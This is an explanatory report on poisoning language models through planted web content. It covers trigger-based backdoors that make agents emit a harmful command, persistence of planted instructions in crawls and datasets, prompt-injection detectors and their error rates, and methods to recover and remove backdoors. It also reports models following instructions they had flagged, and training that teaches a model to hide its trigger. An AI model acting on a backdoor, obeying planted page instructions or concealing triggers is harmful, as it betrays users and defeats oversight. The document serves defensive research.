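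Control tests suggest that the poison caused the behaviour. Clean models never produced the command, even when the prompt contained a trigger. Without a trigger, the poisoned agents never produced it on a standard set of tasks, and produced it in at most 0.06 per cent of responses to other harmless tasks. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on general benchmarks and at writing correct commands.

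The researchers checked the text of the responses for the command but did not let it take over a computer. They also asked another model to judge a sample, and it rated 98.5 per cent of the commands produced with the ordinary trigger as ones that would run. In a product, a separate program could refuse to run such commands, serving the same purpose as the spending limit or confirmation screen described earlier. Hu and colleagues recommend restrictions of this sort, which can work even if the developer does not know that the model has a backdoor.

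The agents were also clearly weaker than those people pay for in 2026. After all their training, the 4-billion-parameter models produced exactly the expected command in only about 12 per cent of ordinary test tasks, though some of their other answers may have been acceptable.

### Smaller amounts of poison

Hu and colleagues also found that 250 documents is not a universal threshold. With that number, the harmful command never appeared in the finished agents for either trigger in the two smaller models or for the ordinary trigger in the largest.

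The comparison with gibberish is not exact. The 250 documents in the largest model's training data contained about 50,000 tokens, whereas the documents Souly and colleagues used contained about 420,000. Each of the smaller tests was also a single training run. Still, five runs without a success are good evidence that the number of documents needed for one backdoor is not necessarily enough for another.

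In the largest model, the rare trigger had some effect at lower doses. The rate of at least one success in 32 attempts was 20.0 per cent in a run with 0.1 per cent poison, 0.8 per cent with 50,000 poisoned documents and 1.4 per cent with 2,500. The rate was higher with 2,500 documents than with 50,000 probably because of random variation between runs. The 1.4 per cent rate is also very low, and the matching single-attempt rate was 0.07 per cent, or about one response in 1,400.

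The smaller experiments do not confirm that a fixed number of documents works equally well at every size. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, the three models' rates were 0.6, 20.8 and 0.8 per cent, from smallest to largest. If the rule for gibberish applied here, these rates should have been similar, even though the larger models also trained on more clean text. But repeated runs in the main experiment varied widely, from 24.4 to 83.5 per cent for the middle model with the ordinary trigger, for example, so one run at each size can neither establish nor refute the rule for agents.

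### Does size make a model more vulnerable?

Less of the slant in Graf and colleagues' experiments survived post-training in larger models, whereas Hu and colleagues' command backdoor was stronger in larger models. Several obvious explanations don't account for this difference.

The way success was counted doesn't explain the difference between the two studies, since the command backdoor's single-attempt success rate also rose with model size. The extra post-training steps don't explain it either, because the backdoor already grew stronger with size after the models had learned from example answers, the only post-training step Graf and colleagues used. The difference also can't simply be that small models behave one way and large models another, because the model sizes in the two studies overlap between 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters.

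The contrast is sharper given how much poison each model read. In their main experiment, Hu and colleagues gave all three model sizes the same amount of poison. In the other study, larger models trained on more data, so at a fixed percentage of poison the largest read 20 times as much as the smallest, yet it kept less of the slant after post-training.

A more promising explanation is that post-training affects the two kinds of behaviour differently. A preference between companies affects answers to ordinary questions, and post-training contains many examples of how to answer those. Larger models may adopt the style of those examples more completely. A backdoor depends on a trigger that clean post-training may never include, in which case the model isn't trained to respond to it correctly. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining such a rare association through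 later training.

Two other results fit this account. In the 2024 experiment, safety training removed the backdoor for harmful requests, though the models may have learned that backdoor poorly. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training switched off a related backdoor that someone with access to the fine-tuning data might plant. Hu and colleagues used preference pairs from the same public collection, yet their command backdoor hardly changed. Training on this collection teaches models to avoid harmful answers, which works directly against a backdoor for harmful requests but not against one that inserts a command into routine computer work.

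This remains a hypothesis, because nobody has compared the two behaviours in the same models with the same post-training. It also does not explain why slanted preferences lasted in the 2024 models. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to leak the text they had received, but saw no clear effect of size on the other three behaviours. It is therefore too broad to say that larger models are either easier or harder to poison.

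### From research models to the ones people use

The largest model in the gibberish experiments had 13 billion parameters, and the largest in the agent experiments had 4 billion. Llama 3.1 405B, the open model that DFRLab tested for traces of propaganda, is about 30 times as large as the first and 100 times as large as the second. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* reports training a model on 20.7 trillion tokens, about 80 times as many as the 13-billion-parameter model received and more than 200 times as many as the agents received.

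Hu and colleagues expect the danger to be at least as severe in the most advanced (frontier) models, because attack success rose with each increase in model size they tested. They base this forecast on only three sizes, the largest about a hundredth the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Commercial models also go through longer post-training, and many have an intermediate stage that gives extra weight to high-quality data. The researchers say that nobody knows how that stage would affect the poisoning. More training could erase a backdoor, leave it untouched or, as the example answers did here, teach the model how to use it.

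Nobody has publicly confirmed that a deployed model has a backdoor planted through the web. Lakera, which sells AI security products, relays a claim that a DeepSeek model learned a backdoor from public code, but its account is second-hand and does not establish that the training data caused the behaviour.

The absence of a confirmed case is weaker evidence than it would be for most faults, because standard tests and searches of the training data may both miss a backdoor. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) taught models a secret response that appeared nowhere in their training data by poisoning less than 0.005 per cent of the tokens.

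According to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, instructions in retrieved material are often a more pressing concern than poisoned training data for tools already in use. This seems right for now. An attacker who plants an instruction needs an agent to read one page and obey it, whereas a training backdoor has to get through curation, be learned in pretraining and survive every later stage before anyone can use it.

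## How long does planted content stay potent?

Planted text often stays on a web page for more than a year, and copies can last much longer in archives, training datasets and models. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one that people have downloaded. Text that survives may no longer work, though, and no published study appears to have tested the same planted text on successive models.

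### How old the instructions are

Khodayari and colleagues found instructions on 9,676 pages in Common Crawl's October 2025 crawl. They then searched the Internet Archive, a public library of saved web pages, for copies of those pages from three, six and twelve months earlier. They accepted a copy only if it was dated within a week of the target date.

| Time before October 2025 | Pages with a saved copy | Copies with an instruction | Share |
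|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9,236 | 8,600 | 93.1% |
| 6 months | 8,896 | 6,877 | 77.3% |
| 12 months | 8,620 | 5,672 | 65.8% |

Among pages with a copy from a year earlier, about two-thirds already carried an instruction in that copy. Another 1,056 pages had no such copy, mainly because they were new or short-lived. If none of those 1,056 pages carried an instruction a year earlier, the share for the whole set falls to 59 per cent.

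These figures describe the age of instructions that were still online in October 2025. They can't show how quickly people remove such text, because the sample left out every page whose owner had already removed it. Suppose 10 pages carried an instruction in October 2024, all 10 kept it, and five more pages added one during the year. A researcher who starts from the 15 pages online in October 2025 will find that 10 of them, or 67 per cent, carried the instruction a year earlier. Now suppose 100 pages carried it in 2024, 90 removed it, and five more added it. The researcher again finds 15 pages and gets 67 per cent, even though 90 per cent of the original instructions are gone.

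A single crawl also over-represents long-lived text. An instruction that stays up for a year can appear in about twelve monthly crawls, compared with one or two for an instruction that stays up for a month. The figures count pages rather than operators, so a few operators who forgot about a line in their server settings could account for much of the persistence.

### How many had gone by January 2026

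To measure removal, researchers have to track a fixed set of instructions over time. Khodayari and colleagues did this for the 4,608 instructions in the part of a page that a browser can display. When they tried to load those pages in January 2026, about three months after the crawl, 1,583 of the instructions (34 per cent) were missing and another 86 were on pages that no longer loaded.

The losses occurred on 95 of the 298 hosts, so one large site did not cause them all. Reported causes include expired listings, changed forms and deleted content. Some sites show automated browsers a different page, which can make an instruction look deleted when it isn't. To reduce this error, the researchers reloaded pages in an ordinary browser and checked them by hand.

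A third of these instructions vanished in three months, yet 93 per cent of the archived pages had already carried one three months before the crawl. The difference may arise because the two checks covered different text. The look back included instructions in the technical information that a server sends and in other places that browsers never display. The January check covered only displayable text, which includes job advertisements and other listings that expire.

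The 1,583 missing instructions were only about 10 per cent of the full collection of 15,387. If all the instructions outside the displayable text were still in place, about 90 per cent of the collection survived those three months, close to the 93 per cent in the look back. Nobody rechecked those instructions in January, so this calculation shows only that the two results are compatible.

The most likely explanation is that some planted instructions last longer than others. A line in a server's settings stays until someone changes it, while a job advertisement comes down when the employer fills the post. If displayable instructions kept disappearing at 34 per cent every three months, fewer than one in five would remain after a year. The loss would probably slow, though, because the short-lived listings would go first. Testing this would take more than one follow-up.

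There are no comparable measurements for false claims. The baker's sentence about her prize has no expiry date, so it might outlast most job advertisements, but that is a guess.

### Copies that outlast the page

After the baker deletes her sentence, it can survive in an assistant's memory and in Common Crawl's earlier copies. Skrenta (2025) explains in *Setting the Record Straight* that Common Crawl cannot edit its files after publication without breaking their integrity. When a publisher asks for a page to be removed, Common Crawl leaves it out of later crawls and blocks access through its public search tools.

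Skrenta, who runs Common Crawl, was replying to an *Atlantic* article that accused the organisation of misleading publishers about removals. He rejects the accusation, but both sides describe the files similarly. PPC Land reports that none of the archive's content files appeared to have changed since 2016, and quotes Skrenta as telling the magazine's reporter, "You can't delete anything from it."

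Even large publishers have struggled to get their own articles removed from Common Crawl. Press Gazette reports that Common Crawl agreed to remove material from *The New York Times*, but that *The Atlantic* still found it there in November 2025. Someone who wants a stranger's false claim removed is probably in a weaker position, because Common Crawl describes its removal process as one for publishers and rights-holders.

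Common Crawl has also set up a registry for users of the archive, listing material that owners have asked it to exclude. Developers can consult the registry when they build a new dataset, but it does not change the copies they have already downloaded.

Deleting a page early still helps, because a page that stays up longer can leave more copies behind. Models seem more likely to memorise a text when it is repeated, as with the RT article about Ukrainian laboratories.

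### Old crawls in new datasets

Developers still use crawls more than ten years old. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) gives the range of crawls behind three widely used datasets: 2013 to 2025 for FineWeb-Edu, 2013 to 2024 for Nemotron-CC, and 2013 to 2022 for DCLM-Baseline. *TiC-LM* (2025) describes another dataset, built from 114 crawls between May 2013 and July 2024. A sentence that its author deleted in 2014 could therefore be in the training data of a model released this year.

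The old crawls themselves are also still available to researchers. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) drew on all 71 crawls that Common Crawl published between January 2019 and August 2026, which together hold 194.9 billion page captures.

Finished datasets also stay in use long after their newest page was written. MobileLLM-R2, a model described in 2026, was trained partly on DCLM, which contains nothing archived after December 2022. Any planted text in DCLM was at least three years old when the description appeared. But the early cut-off also protects the dataset. ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022, so DCLM can contain hardly any text written to influence ChatGPT or its successors.

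The page of nonsense that Zhang and colleagues found in FineWeb would remain there even if the owner of the Nepenthes maze took the site offline. FineWeb's maintainers could publish a corrected version, but everyone who has the old one would have to replace it.

### How long models stay in service

Cleaning a dataset does not change a model already trained on it, but post-training removed most of the slant in some experiments. DFRLab therefore overstates the problem when it argues that once harmful content has influenced a model in training, "the only fix is a full (and extremely expensive) retrain".

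A model can also keep using what it learned after that information is out of date. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which code-writing models kept using functions whose developers had marked them as outdated, at rates of 25 to 38 per cent.

Planted text can influence a closed model only until the company withdraws that model and every copy of it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the dates when outside developers lose access to its models. The table compares some of those dates with the date in each version's name.

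| Version | Date in its name | End of access | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | October 2026 | 40 months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | October 2026 | 29 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | October 2026 | 22 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | December 2026 | 20 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 months |

The table isn't enough evidence that service lives are getting shorter, though they seem to be. OpenAI scheduled these five withdrawals for just two dates, so the newer versions necessarily had shorter lives. The list also omits recent versions that will last longer, because their withdrawals haven't been scheduled yet, just as the look back missed instructions that had already been removed.

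OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it withdraws a generally available model, but it can act faster for safety reasons, which would presumably include a backdoor. Some customers may be able to arrange continued access after the withdrawal. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises to preserve its models' weights (their parameters) long term and says it hopes to make past models available again. It has already done so with Claude Opus 3, which it formally retired but still offers to paying subscribers and to developers who ask for it.

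Planted content has no definite end date in open models, because people who downloaded a model can keep running and sharing it after its developer stops distributing it and publishes a better one. When DFRLab published its test in April 2026, Llama 3.1 405B was about two generations behind the leading models, but another company was still hosting it. The model could still reproduce the RT article, which was more than three years old.

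### How long people keep using them

A model affects people only when someone uses it, so its use matters more than its availability. The best records of use come from science. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language technology from 2018 to 2026. Of the 20,575 that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 71.6 per cent relied on at least one version that its developer had since marked for retirement, and 34.3 per cent relied on one that had already shut down. Other researchers can no longer rerun experiments on the shut-down versions through the developer's service. Anyone with a copy of an open model can in principle rerun the work that used it, and 22,883 of the papers used at least one open model.

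Scientists don't seem to use open models for much longer than closed ones, even though they could. Trišović tracked the use of 62 models in research papers up to the end of 2025 and defined a model's lifespan as the time its use stayed above half its peak. Lifespan fell by 23 per cent with each later release year. Models released in 2019 reached peak use after about four years, and those released in 2023 after about a year and a half. A model's release year predicted its lifespan better than whether it was open did.

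Some of this shortening may come from the method. A model released in 2023 that was still gaining users at the end of 2025 had no observed peak, so Trišović had to leave it out, which left only the models that had peaked early. She reports that the result held when she included only models above a minimum age. Her figures also provide little information about businesses, which may keep an old model running for years in a product that works.

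People also adapt open models into new ones. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) compares this activity to citations of a scientific paper, which surge early and then decline slowly. An adapted model starts with everything the original learned, including any backdoor or slant, though further training may weaken these. Planted text can therefore affect models that people create after interest in the original has declined.

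### Does old text lose its force?

Planted text can become less effective with age for several reasons. Developers train their models to resist known wording, and newer models have often done better than older ones when the same attacker tested both. Most of the known wording comes from a few dozen templates, so developers can prepare for it with a fairly small set of examples. Search rankings also change, so a page that an AI search service once put first may drop out of its results. Journalists expose hoaxes too, though the BBC's hoax about a hot-dog champion kept working for some time after it was exposed.

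Planted content can succeed more often over time even as AI systems become less likely to obey it, because the number of successes also depends on how many systems read the page. Suppose the baker adds a hidden line asking AI assistants to recommend her shop. At first, to use invented numbers, one system a day reads the page and obeys 4 per cent of the time, which gives about 15 successes a year. Later models obey only 0.5 per cent of the time, but 50 systems a day read the page, so the line succeeds about 91 times a year.

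Agents can also do more than the early chatbots could. A command to delete files was harmless when chatbots could only answer, but an agent with access to a computer could cause damage by obeying it. A more powerful agent that obeys an old request for random numbers still produces only random numbers, so agents' added powers matter most for the few harmful commands and attempts at data theft, and for whatever people plant next.

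Khodayari and colleagues warn that success rates may rise above the modest levels they measured, because people who plant instructions in the future may adapt them to particular agents. This forecast is plausible, but it concerns new text. The overall danger from planted instructions could grow even as each existing page becomes less effective.

A false claim such as the baker's prize ages differently, becoming less convincing when a reliable page contradicts it and more convincing if other sites copy it. A correction published today can help AI search immediately, but it cannot change a dataset compiled last year.

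Newer models are probably less likely to follow a fixed instruction that developers know about. Nobody publishes how often agents visit the pages that contain it, so it is unknown whether the instruction also succeeds less often in total.

### What a test over time would have to measure

Khodayari and colleagues tested their models in a single round, and Anthropic's comparisons of successive models used attacks made for testing rather than text from real pages. Neither set of tests shows how the effect of the same planted text changes from one generation of models to the next.

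Research on jailbreaks, direct attempts by a user to make a model break its rules, suggests that resistance may not improve steadily from one model to the next. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) applied the same two attack methods to three Claude models. The attacks succeeded 5.8 per cent of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.7 per cent against the newer Fable 5, and 8.2 per cent against the newest, Fable 5.1. These rates don't apply to planted pages, which are a different kind of attack.

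A proper test would use saved copies of real pages containing planted instructions and false claims, so that the owners' later edits couldn't affect the results. Every new model would get the same pages, format, task and tools. It would also get copies without the planted text, because a model may praise a product or make a mistake for other reasons.

Researchers testing whether old planted text still works would need to repeat each trial and include several models from each generation. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that a request that reliably worked on one model reliably worked on a near-identical model only about 75 per cent of the time. A single failure on a new model is therefore poor evidence that an old text has stopped working.

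Some of the pages would have to stay private. Once researchers publish a test, developers may train on it, and a better score may mean only that the model has seen those examples. *SoK* (2026) found that newer models resisted both familiar and new harmful requests better than older models did, with a slightly larger gain on the familiar ones. Comparing scores on public and private pages would show how much of any improvement extends to unfamiliar text.

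Researchers also need access to the older models so that they can repeat earlier trials when they change their methods. Angermeir and colleagues, cited by Dong and colleagues, tried to reproduce 85 studies that relied on OpenAI's models and could not fully reproduce any of them. In Dong and colleagues' own collection, only 14 per cent of the mentions of closed models gave an exact version. Including a few open models in every round would provide a fixed point of comparison.

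The researchers should record for each trial whether the planted text reached the model, whether the model detected it, and whether it changed the answer or led to an action. A separate test on the live web could measure how often AI systems still find the original pages. Without these measurements, researchers couldn't tell whether a fall in successes meant that models had become more resistant or only that search engines had stopped returning the pages.

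## How can planted content be found, and what can be done then?

Planted content is easiest to deal with while it is still on a web page or in a training dataset, where someone can ignore or delete the text. Once a model has trained on it, there is no separate passage to delete, and the tools for finding hidden behaviour in models have so far worked mainly on small ones.

| Where to look | Who can look | What they can do |
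|---|---|---|
| Web page | Search and agent companies, security researchers, the site's owner | Ignore the text, leave out the page or block the site |
| Training data | Anyone, if the archive or dataset is public; otherwise only the developer | Remove the text before training |
| Finished model | Anyone with enough computing power, if the model is open; otherwise only the developer | Train it further, restrict it, withdraw it or train a new one |

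### Searching web pages

Searches of very large collections usually start with a list of known phrases, because running a language model on every page would cost too much. Khodayari and colleagues rejected machine-learning detectors for this reason. But a phrase search also matches articles about planted instructions, and only 12,075 of the team's 27,860 matches in Common Crawl were real instructions.

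Even that 43 per cent overstates the phrase list's precision, because it includes 5,408 matches that the team accepted automatically, all in the technical information that servers send before a page. Reviewers confirmed 6,667 of the other 22,452 matches, or 30 per cent.

For the same reason, Google had its Gemini model check whether each match fitted the rest of its page before people reviewed the results. Instructions to AI systems fit in a security tutorial, for example, but are out of place in a recipe.

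Reviewers can correct and count the false alarms from a phrase search, but they can't tell how many planted instructions it missed, because they see only the pages it flagged. The search may miss instructions in other languages or unfamiliar wording. It may also miss instructions hidden by cloaking, in which a site shows a scanner a different page from the one it shows an AI agent.

A company that runs an agent can avoid the cloaking problem by examining the page its agent received. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started from pages that a browsing agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. An AI classifier had flagged about 603,000 of the pages, and a search for 25 text patterns found more. Several of the researchers work at Perplexity, which makes the AI browser Comet.

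After removing duplicates, the team had 1.09 million candidate pages. Three AI models judged each page twice, and the team kept the 58,036 pages judged to contain a planted instruction at least four times out of six. Even if the classifier had flagged all of these pages, the vote confirmed only about one in ten of its 603,000 flags.

In 24 per cent of the final collection, the instruction and the page shared no language. Most often, an English instruction appeared on a page in another language, so a scanner that examined only English pages would have missed it.

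### How often detectors are wrong

Chen and colleagues then tested detectors on 9,175 pages with a planted instruction and a copy of each page without it. Without these pairs, a detector could score well by learning which topics or writing styles are common on attacked pages. The table gives results for HTML pages. The share caught is calculated from the published accuracy and false-alarm rates, given that half the test pages contained a planted instruction.

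| Detector | Planted instructions caught | Clean pages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 1.4% |

Most of the general-purpose models either raised many false alarms or missed many instructions. Claude Fable 5.1, which is not in the table, refused to judge at least a quarter of the pages. If a product treated those refusals as warnings, the model's false-alarm rate on HTML would rise from 6.5 to 23.6 per cent.

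BrowseSafe-Guard, a small detector built for this task, costs about 18 cents per 1,000 pages, compared with at least $18.95 for the leading general models. But it was trained on 29,500 other pairs from the same collection, while the other models received only a written prompt. Its false alarm rate rose to 7.4 per cent on pages converted to Markdown, a simple text format.

The collection also favours detectors in general. Except for some older pages from an earlier benchmark, it includes only pages that an existing detector had marked as suspicious and in which AI models had recognised the instruction. The test therefore can't show how many instructions all of these systems miss.

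False alarms would be a much larger problem on the open web, where only about one archived page in 124,000 contains a known instruction. Among 124,000 archived pages, a detector with BrowseSafe-Guard's error rate would flag roughly 1,700 clean pages along with the one real case. Ordinary pages may be easier to judge than those in the test, but a tenth of that error rate would still produce about 170 false alarms.

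False alarms also add up when a detector examines a page in pieces. In *WAInjectBench* (2025), a combined detector wrongly flagged 2.48 per cent of harmless passages. The test's comment pages averaged 6.717 passages. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm per page is 1 − (1 − 0.0248)^6.717, or 15.5 per cent. The true figure is probably lower, because one confusing page may cause several of the errors.

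A model that recognises a planted instruction can still follow it. Chen and colleagues gave 15 models ordinary tasks on the attacked pages and asked another model to judge whether they followed the instructions. In 74 per cent of the cases where a model followed them, it had flagged the same page when asked to look for attacks. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the instruction on 19.7 per cent of pages, and GPT-5.5 did so on 2.0 per cent.

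Many of those cases may have been partial or harmless. When a program checked whether the instruction's full aim had been achieved in a sample of tasks, the original instructions succeeded against Sonnet 5 only 2 per cent of the time. Even so, developers need to run detection as a separate step, with a program that acts on the warning before the agent continues.

### Ignoring a passage or blocking a site

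The mildest response to a warning is to remove the suspicious passage and let the agent read the rest. A search company can also leave the page out of an answer or block the whole site. False alarms are common, which is a reason to prefer the milder responses, since wrongly removing a sentence usually does little harm. Blocking a jobs board because of one listing would cut users off from every other employer on it.

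Blocking a site makes more sense when its owner planted the text. DFRLab points out that AI companies can exclude propaganda sites when their systems search the web. This stops a system from reading the claims on those sites, but it can still find the same claims on others.

These detectors would also miss the baker's invented prize, because her sentence contains no instruction. Finding it requires checking the claim, as discussed earlier for AI search.

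The detectors will need updating as planted instructions change. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that a company cannot solve indirect prompt injection once and then leave it behind. Outsiders can check the progress only if companies publish both misses and false alarms, as Chen and colleagues did. Google instead published categories, examples and a percentage rise from its scan.

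### Auditing the training data

Anyone can audit Common Crawl because it publishes its archived pages and an index of their addresses and capture times. An auditor can look up a suspicious address and download the archived copies. Zhang and colleagues started with 173 candidate addresses before settling on the eight described earlier.

Counting addresses in Common Crawl's index can greatly overstate how much propaganda the archive holds. DFRLab found that Common Crawl had archived many sites from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms that spreads state media content. But the copies it spot-checked contained no article text, because the sites load their articles with a program that Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run.

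Audits of this kind depend on a good list of suspects. People who run poisoning tools often announce them, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers use those announcements as warnings. Operators who don't announce their tools are less likely to be listed.

Duplicate removal works without such a list. A program compares the text of documents and keeps one from each group that is nearly identical. This worked well on the blogger's tarpit described earlier, which reused a small pool of pages under many addresses. Its 179 archived copies contained only 55 distinct documents. Duplicate removal caught only 16 of 525 copies from Nepenthes and Poison Fountain, because their pages were nearly all different.

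The same variety defeats text fingerprints, which work like the hashes dataset makers use to check pictures. A fingerprint can find other copies of a known document, but Poison Fountain generates new text for every visitor, so the text an auditor receives today won't match what a crawler saved last month.

Zhang and colleagues relied on source records, which show the address a document came from and when the crawler fetched it. These records can identify generated text even if nobody has seen the same words before. But they work less well when an ordinary website passes on text from a poisoning service, because the records then show only the website's address.

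### Can AI judges find false documents?

A developer could try to read for errors instead, using a language model as the judge. Zhang and colleagues compared six AI judges with human reviewers on Poison Fountain's output, where people had found errors in 68 per cent of the samples. They measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for agreement that could arise by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

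Here p_o is the share of documents on which two judges agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Correcting for chance matters because a judge that called every document defective would agree with the reviewers 68 per cent of the time but have a kappa of 0.

The AI judges' kappas ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, while the kappa for the three people was 0.92. If an AI judge, like the people, called 68 per cent of the documents defective, chance alone would produce agreement on 56 per cent of them (0.68² + 0.32²). The AI judges' kappas would then correspond to actual agreement of roughly 63 to 81 per cent, and the people's to 97 per cent. The comparison is approximate because the researchers used one version of kappa for pairs and another for the group of three, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

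A judge of this quality could help people decide which documents to examine first. If it automatically deleted documents from a crawl where very few contained deliberate errors, it would probably remove far more good text than bad.

### Removing text before training

Once an audit has identified planted text, a developer can delete it before training, which takes far less work than repairing a model later. Hu and colleagues argue that a filter would need to catch nearly all of the poison, because small amounts can have an effect. Their warning is fair, but partial removal is still worthwhile, because the rare trigger worked far less often at lower doses in their largest model.

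They also suggest giving more weight to trusted sources and less to anonymous web text. This doesn't require recognising each poisoned document, but it would also reduce the influence of honest people who write on small websites and forums.

Outsiders can search FineWeb and the training data for Olmo 3, but only the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can audit the full training data for those models.

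### Canary strings

A canary string is a long random sequence of characters that someone puts in a document so that the document is easy to find in training data. It isn't meant to change how a model behaves. People who write tests for language models put canary strings in them because a model that has trained on the answers will get a misleading score. Developers can search their training data for the string and delete any document that contains it.

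The string can also reveal that a model was trained on a document. An auditor gives the model the first part of the string and asks it to continue. If 20 random digits are missing, there are 10^20 possible endings, so a model that supplies the right one has almost certainly seen the string. The baker could put a canary on her page and, if a later model completed it, conclude that the model had trained on the page or a copy.

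If a model fails to reproduce a canary string, that is weak evidence that the page containing it was left out of training. Models memorise only a small part of their training data, and curation may have removed the string but kept the rest of the page. Canaries are also voluntary labels, and people who plant false claims have no reason to add them. Canaries may be most useful against poisoning in research, where harmless marked pages could help show which kinds of web text get through a company's private filters.

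Other rare details can serve the same purpose by accident. DFRLab found that Llama 3.1 405B could give the phone numbers of companies named in press releases. A model is very unlikely to produce a correct phone number by chance, though it could have learned the number from a different page.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Standard benchmarks consist of ordinary questions, which a backdoored model answers normally. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the poisoned models with 4 billion parameters scored an average of 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks and the clean model scored 58.3 per cent, so the scores did not reveal the harmful command.

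Testers can't try every possible trigger. One small model in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which allows about 2.4 billion two-token phrases and 119 trillion three-token phrases. A trigger may be longer than that.

A completion test, such as the one DFRLab used for propaganda, can show only that a model memorised a text the auditor already has, not that the text changed the model's behaviour. To find an unknown backdoor, auditors need a method that works without knowing the text or trigger in advance.

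### Recovering unknown triggers

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies partly on models memorising their training data. The researchers found that backdoored models tend to leak parts of the data that poisoned them. The scanner collects these leaks, picks out suspicious strings and tests how the model responds to each. A trigger often draws an unusual amount of the model's attention and makes its output much more predictable. A close variant of the trigger may also activate the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't always have to find the exact wording.

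According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true rate of false alarms could still be around 20 per cent. The scanner also recovered a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models whose backdoors made them write insecure code, which varies in wording. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. Microsoft says the scanner should be one of several defences.

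In November 2026, Khilar showed that an auditor can sometimes find part of a trigger without running the suspect model. The method compares the model's parameters before and after fine-tuning, and measures how strongly the changes affect each token. Many tokens stand out after any fine-tuning, so the method also needs several clean fine-tuned models for comparison. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger.

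For comparison, Khilar cites an earlier contest in which trigger-finding methods had a recall of about 0.16, little better than guessing. But Khilar also found that an attacker who knew the new method could defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

The need for a trusted starting version is an even bigger obstacle for text planted on the web. If a model learned its backdoor in pretraining, the version before fine-tuning has it too, so comparing that version with the fine-tuned one may not reveal the backdoor.

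In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train another public model, which they assume is clean, to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. This method doesn't require an earlier version of the suspect model. The prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the imitator doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. The two models should then differ most on prompts related to that behaviour.

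The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by the size of that difference, so that an auditor could start with the most suspicious. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the scores for eight backdoored models ranged from 0.40 to 0.91, versus 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. The researchers had deliberately included a few groups related to the triggers. Haselhorst and colleagues expect any large collection of prompts to contain such groups, but an auditor whose collection didn't would probably get worse results.

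They also looked for the leaks that Microsoft's scanner relies on, but found only weak evidence that a model they had backdoored themselves had memorised the poisoned data. A model that passes one scan may therefore fail the other, so auditors have good reason to use both.

Most of these tests used backdoors that researchers added after pretraining. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) instead examined models of up to 24 billion parameters that had learned harmless language-switching triggers in pretraining. Some internal components that the models normally used to write in French or German also responded to the triggers. A detector that looks for unusual components could miss a backdoor of this kind.

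Detection may also have theoretical limits. Khilar reviews proofs that someone who sets a model's parameters directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient test. People who plant text on the web don't have that control, and Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that backdoors learned from data can in principle be reconstructed from the model.

Microsoft's scanner and the other two methods need access to the model's internals. Outside researchers can use these methods on open models, but for a closed model they depend on the developer to run the methods and publish the results.

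### Is full retraining the only remedy?

In some experiments, ordinary post-training removed most of a model's slant, so DFRLab's claim that only a full retrain can fix a model is too strong. But post-training barely weakened the command backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted.

Training designed to remove backdoors may do better. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites one method that disturbs a model's internal activity during training and teaches it to behave well anyway. This improved backdoor removal in the models tested, even without information about the trigger. *DUP* (2025) identifies poisoned examples, then trains a small set of added parameters to make the model unlearn them, without retraining the whole model. It reports consistent success across several models and kinds of attack, but a developer would need to have the poisoned examples to use it.

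A model with one known backdoor may also have unknown ones. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) studies whether removing the known backdoor also weakens the others. It uses models with eight harmless backdoors and removes one at a time.

Finding a backdoor inside a model doesn't necessarily show how to remove it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) identified internal features that detected a trigger almost perfectly, but switching many of them off rarely stopped the behaviour, which other features controlled. When Khilar restored all the parameters that the method had examined to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97 per cent of the time.

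Repairs are also hard to confirm. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't easily tell whether further training has removed a backdoor or only made it harder to find. Hubinger and colleagues, cited by Haselhorst and colleagues, found that training against attacks can teach a model to hide its trigger better.

False claims are easier to check for than backdoors because they need no trigger. Once someone has noticed a chatbot repeating the false claim about the baker's prize, the developer can train the model on correct answers and ask about the prize again in different ways. This kind of repair is more plausible for propaganda, which DFRLab was writing about, than for a secret backdoor.

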